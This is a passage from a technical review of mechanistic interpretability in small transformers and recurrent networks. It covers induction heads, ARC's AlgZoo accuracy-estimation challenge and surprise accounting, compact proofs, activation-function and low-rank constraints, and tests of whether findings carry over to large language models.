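The random vectors of the 2025 model prevent the network from memorising anything about particular tokens. Real text has stable associations, such as "New" with "York", which a network can exploit without using the context. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the symmetry argument to data that contain such pairs. They assumed that swapping any associated pair for another leaves the data equally probable, whereas the earlier argument allowed any rotation.

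The theory covers transformers with any number of layers and heads, on a broad class of lookup tasks. For a transformer with two layers and one head in each, 28 numbers describe the attention scores and output weights. Four of them grew large when Musat and colleagues trained the network. Three were the α, β and γ of the induction head, and the fourth, δ, produced a memorised partner for the current token.

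Memorisation needs only one number, and δ grew first. It then slowed the growth of the induction head, because the network had little left to gain on prompts it could already answer. Let r be the share of queries that use rare tokens, which have no memorised partner. Let v be the share of the remaining queries for which the context gives an answer other than the usual one. Once the network has fully learned its associations, and if the vocabulary is large, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

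r + (1 − r)v

of what it would otherwise be. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. If the usual answer is always right (v = 0), it is only 0.1. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times among a much larger number of other pairs, the gradient is about b times as large. These results explain earlier experiments in which rare tokens, variable meanings and repetition within a document all encouraged in-context learning.

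The main theorem proves that if a network's weights already have the required structure, training preserves it. It does not prove that training creates the structure, but a network that Musat and colleagues trained from random weights did move towards it. Learning curves were again similar when only α, β, γ and δ could change. The theory also assumes fixed value matrices and omits feed-forward layers and normalisation, although Musat and colleagues discuss how to extend it to all three.

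Small circuits of this kind may leave out some of what a trained network does. Musat and colleagues found that the circuits in deeper transformers trained on a two-step lookup had extra components that raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

A third layer also lets several induction heads compete, because the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit won. A large starting weight in the circuit for layers 2 and 3 tended to help that circuit. But the circuit for layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight both in itself and in the circuit for layers 2 and 3. They explain that the circuit for layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one for layers 1 and 3, which removes a competitor of the circuit for layers 1 and 2. The size of a circuit's own starting weights was therefore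 not enough to predict whether it would win.

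## Checking that the analysis explains the network's performance

An analysis can correctly describe a network's main circuit without fully explaining how well the network performs, as the extra components in the deeper transformers show.

*AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026, shows how large this gap can be. Its best-studied networks are ReLU RNNs with no biases. They receive a short list of random numbers, one at a time, and have to report the position of the second-largest. After the last number, the network produces one output for each position, and its answer is the position with the largest output.

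### From a description to an accuracy figure

The weakest evidence for an analysis is a plausible description of what the units do, such as "this unit stores the largest number so far". Even if the description closely fits the unit's activity, the rest of the network may not use that activity.

A description of a network is more convincing if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. They concluded that attention depended on the numbers' sizes and hardly at all on their order. If so, removing the position-dependent part of the attention scores should not reduce accuracy. When they removed it, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*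 also used interventions to check a proposed account of a small image network. But an intervention usually tests one part of an account, and it can't show that the parts together produce the observed accuracy.

A researcher can also set a network's weights by hand to carry out the proposed algorithm, then run the network. If it performs well, the algorithm is complete enough to do the task, though the trained network may still use a different one.

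The strongest test is a mechanistic estimate, which is an accuracy figure deduced from a network's weights and structure. It has to account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. But such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, 10 per cent counts as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before we do any analysis. We therefore also need a way to judge how good an estimate is.

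### A network with ten parameters

The smallest of these networks has two units and receives two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. If h₁ and h₂ are the units' activities and x is the input, ARC's hand-built version is

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(−h₁(t) + h₂(t) + x(t))

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₁(t) − h₂(t) − x(t))

The network's outputs are h₁ − h₂ for the first position and h₂ − h₁ for the second. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 1. The hidden state starts at (0, 0), and the 3 moves it to (3, 0). When the 1 arrives, the totals are −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the state becomes (0, 2). The outputs are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

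This works for any two different numbers. After the first number, a, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals a, whether a is positive or negative. After the second number, b, the outputs are b − a and a − b, so the larger output always belongs to the smaller number.

The trained network is similar to the hand-built one but less tidy. ARC rescaled the units so that the input weights were 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Every weight then had the same sign as in the hand-built network. The weight from each unit to itself was between −1 and 0, and the weights between the units were at least 1.

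For example, suppose these weights are −0.8 and 1.2 and the output weights are still the hand-built ones. If the first number is 1 and the second is b, the final state is (ReLU(b − 0.8), ReLU(1.2 − b)). The network chooses the second position when the second output is larger than the first.

| Second number | Units that are on | Second output minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Only unit 2 | 2.4 − 2b, always positive |
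| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Both | 4 − 4b, positive if b is below 1 |
| Above 1.2 | Only unit 1 | 1.6 − 2b, always negative |

The answer is right in all three cases. The outer two have a margin for error, but the middle one depends on a precise balance between the 4 that comes from the first number and the 4 that multiplies the second.

Doubling both inputs doubles every activity, so only the direction of the point (a, b) in the plane matters. The linear regions are therefore wedges that meet at the origin, three for positive a and three for negative a. In the real network, the two coefficients in each middle wedge agree to about one part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line a = b by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each middle wedge.

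With independent Gaussian inputs, every direction is equally likely, so the predicted error rate is the total tilt divided by a full circle, or 1/(2π × 2,048), which is about 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this.

### Error for a given amount of computation

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate partly by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The ten-parameter estimate does very well by this measure because it took only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure such a rare error.

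The comparison is meaningful only if the estimate doesn't itself use sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the difference with a function whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. If 100 inputs are tested and all give an output of 1, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate can count only the tested inputs, so if there are 1,024 possible inputs, it rises to just 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Raising it to 1 requires a structural reason why the output is always 1.

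An estimate for one network could also be close by luck. ARC therefore proposes averaging the squared error over many networks, either copies of the original with noise added to their weights or networks trained from different random seeds. The second option is better but takes more compute.

### Counting surprise

ARC also uses surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's performance still looks like a coincidence. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The total surprise is the surprise of whatever we had to check for the explanation, plus the surprise of the result given the explanation.

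ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

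Without an explanation, each output of TRUE for the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. The last explanation requires 22 further checks that the two halves match. After those checks, none of the outputs is surprising, because "X or not X" is always true.

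In the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude, which came to 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer wedges added 4 bits. The two close matches in the middle wedges added 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹, bringing the total to about 40 bits. The rescaling and the algebra would have been the same for any weights, so they add no bits.

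ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. In the circuit example, by contrast, ARC knew exactly how much structure there was to find because it had built the circuit.

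### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every linear region is acceptable for six wedges, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of time steps. In a longer task, the checks would soon involve more bits than the weights contain, and they would take far more computation than sampling.

ARC next studied a network with four units and 32 parameters, which receives three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the number of checks. It also produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that need different amounts of computation, and both roughly matched the results of sampling. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

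The 432-parameter network has 16 units, receives ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here ARC looked for units with a recognisable role. Two of them, after rescaling, approximately follow

m(t+1) = ReLU(m(t) + e(t))

e(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − m(t) − e(t))

The unit m stores the largest number before the latest one, and e is the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, or zero if no number has been positive yet.

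| Latest number | m | e | m + e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These equations also predict the effect of an intervention. If we set e to zero just after the 3 arrives, the pair loses the 3, and its running maximum after the next number is 2.

Three more units use this pair. One measures how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. The other two make the same comparison but leave out one recent number, either the second-to-last or the third-to-last.

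Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. If we leave out each number of 1, 3, 2, 5 in turn, the maxima are 5, 5, 5 and 3. The maximum changes only when we leave out the largest number, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten such maxima, and it is right 99 per cent of the time.

This hand-built network shows that the algorithm works, but it is a poor model of the trained one. It needs 22 units, while the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to hand-built ones. Only five of the trained units have the simple connections described above, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The equations are approximate even for those five, and the errors matter more in the units that depend on several others. The analysis therefore does not explain why accuracy is 95.3 per cent rather than,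 say, 90 or 99.

Sampling is also hard to improve on here. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which is very little for a modern computer. That many runs typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC's public challenge is to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same amount of computation, and it would regard success as a major breakthrough.

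### Attempts on the challenge

Martin Keane replied to the challenge on LessWrong, an online forum. Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent when all the inputs except the largest two were set to zero, and that removing almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply. When the largest number came first, the pattern of active units depended on the gap between the two numbers' positions. If the active units at each step are fixed, the network is linear, like the piecewise-linear networks discussed earlier. Keane used this to calculate the final hidden state from the two numbers and their positions.

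This analysis is more than a description, because it follows the computation from input to final state. But it covers only lists in which the other eight numbers are zero. The network makes no mistakes on those lists, so its 4.7 per cent error rate comes from the numbers that the analysis leaves out. Keane was unsure whether the work met the brief, and it does not include an accuracy estimate to compare with one from sampling. Another reader used the two largest numbers so far to fit the activity of four units closely, but did not examine most of the other units.

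ARC's researchers have made more progress on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs. In a wide network, the total input to each unit is close to Gaussian. If that total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average output of a ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The simplest version of the paper's method carries such averages forward from layer to layer. More accurate versions also track the correlations between units and how their activity departs from a Gaussian.

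On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that the method has an advantage on sufficiently wide networks, but the proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs.

This does not meet the challenge either, because the 432-parameter network is trained and recurrent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, since they use the same weights at every step, which allows more complicated structure to arise. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that trained networks are essential for practical use and that research on them is continuing. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, but it is also about random feedforward networks.

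### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof is stricter than an estimate because it guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for their transformers, which take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward layers.

The transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 10, 40, 41, 5, the 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, the 40 gets about 23 per cent, and the others get almost none.

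Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. The table compares three of them.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the calculation for each list | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the numbers. If the network is right on every simplified list containing only the largest number, the final number and at most one other number from the original list, it must also be right on the original list. Trying every input would take about four million times as much computation as this proof.

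The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It assumes the worst case for much of what this finding leaves out, so its guarantee is much weaker.

Testing a network on every input gives a perfectly tight guarantee of its performance but requires no understanding of how it works, so a tight guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to score an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same length that assumed attention depended only on size, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks where that assumption was more accurate.

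The main difficulty is that worst-case errors add up. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it rules that out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless.

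For this reason, ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. It prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies this approach to the same kind of transformer. His argument roughly follows the proof in the middle row of the table but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are. However, an estimate can be wrong if the errors are related.

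### Whether the standard is too strict

Most of the studies in earlier sections would not meet ARC's standard, but most don't need to. Sussillo and Barak wanted to know whether saddles were involved in switching between memories. Their experiment with gradually stronger pulses was a suitable test of that, and deducing the network's accuracy to a fraction of a per cent would have added little.

Even an explanation that meets the standard might not help a scientist much. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates. A neuroscientist looking for a mechanism to test in an animal would learn more from the two equations for the running maximum.

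ARC replies that it has a different goal, to estimate how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. Suppose this happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. A partial description of the system would not be enough if it left out one of the ways the catastrophe could happen.

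The 432-parameter network is a reason for scientists to care about the standard too. Trying to derive its accuracy showed that much of the analysis was still missing, even though its running-maximum units are real and a network built on the same idea gets 99 per cent of its answers right. An intervention is enough to support the claim that a circuit contributes to a task, but showing that the circuit explains the network's performance requires something closer to ARC's test.

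It is still uncertain whether anyone can pass that test for trained networks of a useful size. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. He added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

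## Whether the constraint changed the solution

Even a complete analysis describes only the network the modeller built. If the modeller chose its units or limited its rank for convenience, that choice may have determined which mechanism the analysis finds. For example, rank-one networks can select information by context in only one way, so a modeller who trains only rank-one networks will not find the other ways.

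The test is to relax one constraint, retrain networks to the same accuracy, and compare them with the originals. The two sets may differ in their behaviour on inputs outside the training range, their internal dynamics, or their responses to interventions. The accuracy must match because a poorly trained network could differ for that reason alone.

### The choice of activation function

Large recurrent networks can approximate complicated dynamics with any of the common activation functions, so modellers often treat the choice as a detail. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025) compared ReLU, tanh and a sigmoid that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Tolmachev and Engel trained 200 networks of 100 units for each function. In half of them, every unit had to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory (Dale's law),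 and the other half had no further restrictions.

They used three tasks. The main one is the context-dependent choice described earlier, with motion and colour as the two features. In the second, the network responds only if a number is above 0.5, and in the third it remembers a number and reproduces it after a signal.

Tolmachev and Engel compared the 50 best networks of each type on the path of the whole network's activity, the responses of single units, and the positions of the fixed points. For each pair of networks, they aligned the two sets of data as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch. The tanh networks formed a separate group on every measure in all three tasks. Dale's law made less difference than the activation function.

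Some of these differences are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Activity paths and unit responses already differed between the types before training, and they still differed after Tolmachev and Engel shuffled the trained connections. In the main task, the fixed points of untrained and shuffled networks were largely indistinguishable. Differences between the trained networks' fixed points are therefore better evidence that the networks learned different solutions.

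Tolmachev and Engel identified the solutions by fitting an eight-unit circuit to each of the ten best networks of each type. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the cue inhibits the units that carry the irrelevant feature. In the tanh circuits, the cue pushes those units to the top of their range, where further input has almost no effect, and pushes the units that carry the relevant feature to the bottom of theirs. The two groups' contributions to the output cancel until a stimulus arrives.

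A simplified version with one unit per feature shows why this matters. Suppose training uses stimulus strengths s from 0 to 1.

| Strength of irrelevant stimulus | ReLU unit, ReLU(s − 1.5) | Tanh unit, tanh(3s + 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.000 |

The ReLU and tanh units both block the irrelevant feature during training. At a strength of 3, the stimulus overcomes the inhibition of the ReLU unit, but the tanh unit is saturated and barely responds. A tanh unit for the relevant feature, with activity tanh(3s − 3), still responds normally, rising from −0.995 to 0 as s goes from 0 to 1.

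The full networks behaved as the circuits predicted. Irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but had no effect on tanh networks. This is the most convincing result in the study because the behaviour of the full networks doesn't depend on the fit. The fitted circuits might have differed only because each used the same activation function as its network.

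The tanh solution is more robust, but people behave more like the ReLU networks. In the Stroop effect, for example, people make more errors when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Tanh units can also have negative activity, unlike the firing rates of neurons. Tolmachev and Engel therefore suggest that tanh may not be the best choice for modelling the brain. The hand-built low-rank network that selected features by context also relied on saturating tanh units, so it would be a good candidate for the same test.

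The activation function can change how many units a memory needs. One tanh unit can store a bit, as in the equation x = tanh(2x), but one ReLU unit can't. For example, with the update x(t+1) = ReLU(2x(t) − 1), a ReLU unit has fixed points at 0 and 1, but the one at 1 is unstable and activity above it grows without limit. Three tanh units are enough for Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory task, while a ReLU network needs more.

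According to Tolmachev and Engel, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in 2019 that, on some tasks, different architectures had the same fixed-point topology, meaning the pattern of which fixed points lead to which. On a context-dependent task, however, the topology differed between ReLU and tanh networks. Topology also does not describe where the fixed points are, and Tolmachev and Engel found that different positions were associated with different circuits. Two networks with the same topology may therefore generalise differently.

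### Low rank without the restriction

In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) found that training often produces low-rank structure without being forced to, which makes low-rank models more convincing. They trained networks of 256 tanh units to remember two bits, choose by context, or compare two pulses, and let training change every recurrent weight. They split the final weight matrix into its random starting values W₀ and the change ΔW, and replaced ΔW with its closest approximation of a given rank. A rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5 per cent of its initial value.

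A linear network shows where the low rank comes from. Suppose a constant input enters through a vector m and the output is read through a vector w. The network settles at an output of

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m

If the recurrent weights W start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes them by a multiple of wmᵀ, which has rank one. Later steps involve only the same two vectors, so the total change has rank at most two.

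With random starting weights W₀, the first change to the weights is proportional to BᵀwmᵀBᵀ, where B = (I − W₀)⁻¹. This change still has rank one, but it now depends on the particular starting weights. Because it is matched to them, the output grows faster by a factor of 1/(1 − g²)², where g is the strength of the starting weights. This factor is 2.44 when g = 0.6. To the same approximation, shuffling W₀ after training destroys the match and cuts the output to 41 per cent of its target.

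Shuffling also badly damaged the networks trained on the three tasks, unless their starting weights were very weak. The evidence therefore supports low-rank changes to the weights during training, but the complete weight matrix is not low-rank. A model that leaves out the random part may omit something the network uses.

Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, pointed out that the earlier proof assumed an infinitely large linear network that had reached a steady state. They derived limits on the rank of weight changes in finite, nonlinear networks, and fitted networks to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey learning to reach against an external force. A model whose weights changed across trials through only five components did about as well as one whose weights could change freely. But the freely changing model explained only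 about 5 per cent more of the variance than one with fixed weights, so the test concerns a small part of the data.

Real neurons communicate through brief spikes, and most pairs have no direct connection. In *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023) added low-rank connections to a sparse random network of 12,500 spiking neurons. As the low-rank equations predict, an input that overlapped with n produced activity in the plane of m and the input vector, while an input at right angles to n produced activity only along its own direction. The results stayed the same when they deleted every added connection between neurons that the random network left unconnected, even though the added connections that remained no longer formed a low-rank matrix.

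Sparse connections can work because each neuron only needs an estimate of a sum over the population. If a neuron receives 1,000 randomly chosen connections, the average of its inputs typically differs from the population average by about 3 per cent of the spread between inputs. With ten, the difference is about 32 per cent. Deleting connections also weakens the total recurrent input, so the modeller may have to strengthen the remaining ones.

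The agreement with spiking networks requires averaging spikes over times longer than the neurons' time constants, so it doesn't cover mechanisms that depend on exact spike timing. Cimeša and colleagues also put the low-rank structure in by hand, so they showed that spiking networks can use it, but not whether training would produce it.

### When a simpler architecture gives a more complicated account

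Restricting a model's architecture can make its dynamics more complicated. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) simulated noisy spikes from ten neurons driven by a chaotic system with three variables. They fitted two kinds of model to the spikes. One used GRUs, the gated units used in the tiny networks that predict choices. The other was a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a feedforward network with 128 hidden units calculates how fast a few variables change.

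The GRU model needed ten variables to reproduce the firing rates as accurately as a neural ODE did with three. From the true variables, Versteeg and colleagues could explain 94 per cent of the internal activity of the three-variable neural ODE, but never more than 69 per cent for a GRU model of any size. The larger GRU models fitted the data well, but they had dynamics that the simulated system lacked.

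In a GRU network, adding flexibility means adding variables. The same problem arises in a much simpler case. A single unit with the update x(t+1) = tanh(wx(t) + b) has at most three fixed points and can store at most two values. But one variable can store three values if its update rule is more flexible:

x(t+1) = tanh(5x(t) − 5) + tanh(5x(t) + 5)

This equation has stable states at almost exactly −2, 0 and 2, separated by unstable ones at −1 and 1. A rank-one network with two units implements it exactly. A modeller who counted units would say that the memory has two variables, whereas limiting the rank would give the correct count of one.

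This doesn't undermine every result from tiny networks. When Ji-An and colleagues fitted GRUs to simulated agents, the best network had as many units as the agent had variables. Versteeg and colleagues also caution that their models had to reproduce complex neural activity, whereas networks trained on tasks usually have simpler targets. But the number of units in the best-fitting network is only an upper estimate of the number of variables until the modeller tries a more flexible update rule.

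### Different solutions from different seeds

Two networks with the same constraints can still differ, because training starts from random weights. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on familiar inputs only partly predicted its class.

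Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes networks trained from different seeds differ. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each basic task, and stopped training at the same loss. They then compared the networks' dynamics, their recurrent weights (after matching up the units), and how much their errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

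| Change | Disagreement in dynamics | Disagreement in weights | Disagreement on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| More feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The result for larger networks holds when the strength of feature learning stays constant. Otherwise, widening a network can make it lazier and increase disagreement.

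These findings are a problem for tractable models, which are often small networks trained on easy tasks, where dynamics differ most between seeds. Low-rank constraints may hide this variation. If 50 low-rank networks reach the same solution, the constraint itself may be the reason, so the result is weak evidence that the task requires that solution.

Agreement among unrestricted networks isn't conclusive either, because ordinary training favours some solutions over others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way round this, which is to penalise each new network if its activity is linearly related to that of earlier ones. On every task, this produced networks that stored information without fixed-point attractors or slow regions, usually in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some of them did better than the standard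 solutions in difficult new conditions.

Networks trained from different seeds can still share part of a mechanism. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures, but the population that generated the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent in most of them. A shared feature like this is more likely to be a general finding than the full circuit of any one network.

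Interventions can also exaggerate the differences between networks. Suppose one unit's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, where task A needs a and task B needs b. Removing either unit harms both tasks, even though a and b lie in separate directions of the network's activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a case of this in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with softplus units (a smooth version of the ReLU), removing selected units could impair one task and largely spare another. Removing units did not separate the tasks in tanh networks, but the separation appeared when the analysis used directions instead.

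### Simplified stand-ins that fail on new inputs

A modeller can also introduce a constraint after training, by simplifying a network to interpret it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of transformers that had learned to match brackets. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second attention layer finds the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

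Friedman and colleagues reduced that layer's queries and keys to their four most important dimensions. On sentences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original network. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone studying only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

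The usual method keeps the dimensions with the most variance, which aren't always the ones that matter. If one feature of the keys has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, keeping only the first preserves 99 per cent of the variance. That is enough as long as the correct bracket differs from the others in the first feature. But if a new sentence contains two brackets that differ only in the second feature, the stand-in can't distinguish them.

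A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by performing better than it. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on sentences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time.

They found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained on Java code. Simplifying a single attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the results don't show how large the gaps would be for a whole circuit. The gaps are still a reason to repeat Schuessler and colleagues' rank-reduction test on new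 inputs, because that test measured the loss only on the tasks the networks had learned.

### A procedure for relaxing constraints

The modeller should first relax the constraint that the proposed mechanism depends on most directly, for example by replacing tanh with ReLU if a gate works by saturation, or by raising the rank if the network has one selection vector. The next step is to vary what is easy to change, such as the size of the starting weights, the penalties, the number of units and the noise. Vastola and Rajan found that these can affect which solution a linear network learns. Sparse connections and spikes take more work and can wait until the mechanism has passed the easier tests.

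Changing one constraint at a time shows which one matters, but constraints can also interact. For example, Dale's law affected Tolmachev and Engel's ReLU networks but made little difference to their tanh networks. It is therefore worth training at least one version with several constraints relaxed together.

The number of seeds needed depends on how rare a solution the modeller wants to detect. If an alternative appears in 10 per cent of training runs, the chance of not seeing it is 35 per cent with ten seeds and about 0.5 per cent with 50. Ten seeds are enough for a first look at each version, and 50 are a reasonable minimum for claiming that networks usually reach a particular solution. Even if all 50 runs produce the same solution, an alternative could still occur in up to about 6 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

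Held-out tests should be chosen so that the candidate mechanisms would produce different results. Tests of selection by context should include irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training, and tests of memory should include longer delays and disturbances during the delay. Tasks with structure, such as ordered lists or nested brackets, should be tested with new combinations and greater depth. The modeller should run the same tests on any simplified model that stands in for the network, and intervene on directions of activity as well as on single units.

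If a mechanism appears only under the constraint, the claim should include the constraint, as in "rank-one tanh networks select features by saturation" rather than "networks select features by saturation". The report should give the number of seeds that used each mechanism in each version, including failed runs. The brain may still use the mechanism if it shares the constraint. Dale's law has some independent support from biology, but a rank limit chosen to make the equations solvable needs its own evidence, such as a prediction about neural activity that the less restricted networks don't make.

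## Testing whether a finding holds in large deployed models

Relaxing a constraint shows whether a mechanism still appears in a slightly less restricted network. Researchers who study transformers usually want to generalise much further, from a network with a few thousand weights to a language model with billions. Fidelity is how far a finding in the small model also holds in the system it is supposed to explain. The term can refer to four different claims.

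| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The phenomenon occurs | The large model shows the same behaviour on the same measure |
| The same mechanism produces it | Changing the proposed parts alters the behaviour as predicted, and equally large changes to other parts do not |
| The numerical law holds | A formula from the small model, with its constants fixed in advance, predicts measurements in the large one |
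| An intervention has the same effect | The same change to both models has an effect of similar size and direction |

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, the linear model of emergence predicts that skills that appear half as often take twice as long to learn. A large model could show the same pattern through a different mechanism, such as needing a fixed number of examples of each skill. A mechanism can also exist in a large model but contribute very little to the behaviour.

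Most of these tests require access to a model's weights. The language models in the more recent tests below have between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Induction heads in language models

The two-layer induction circuit raised the possibility that language models learn from their prompts in the same way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They identified them by giving each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and checking which heads looked up and copied the right token. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

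In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, just as most of the improvement in in-context learning took place. When changes to the architecture made the heads form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence strong and causal for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and correlational, and warned that something else might explain the correlation.

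Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and then gives "tall", the model can't copy the right answer, "short", because it does not appear in the prompt. But an attention head could help by producing a vector that represents the task of giving the opposite. Researchers call such heads function vector (FV) heads.

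To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer defined the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. If the replacement raises the probability of "short" from 5 to 12 per cent, the head's FV score is 0.07.

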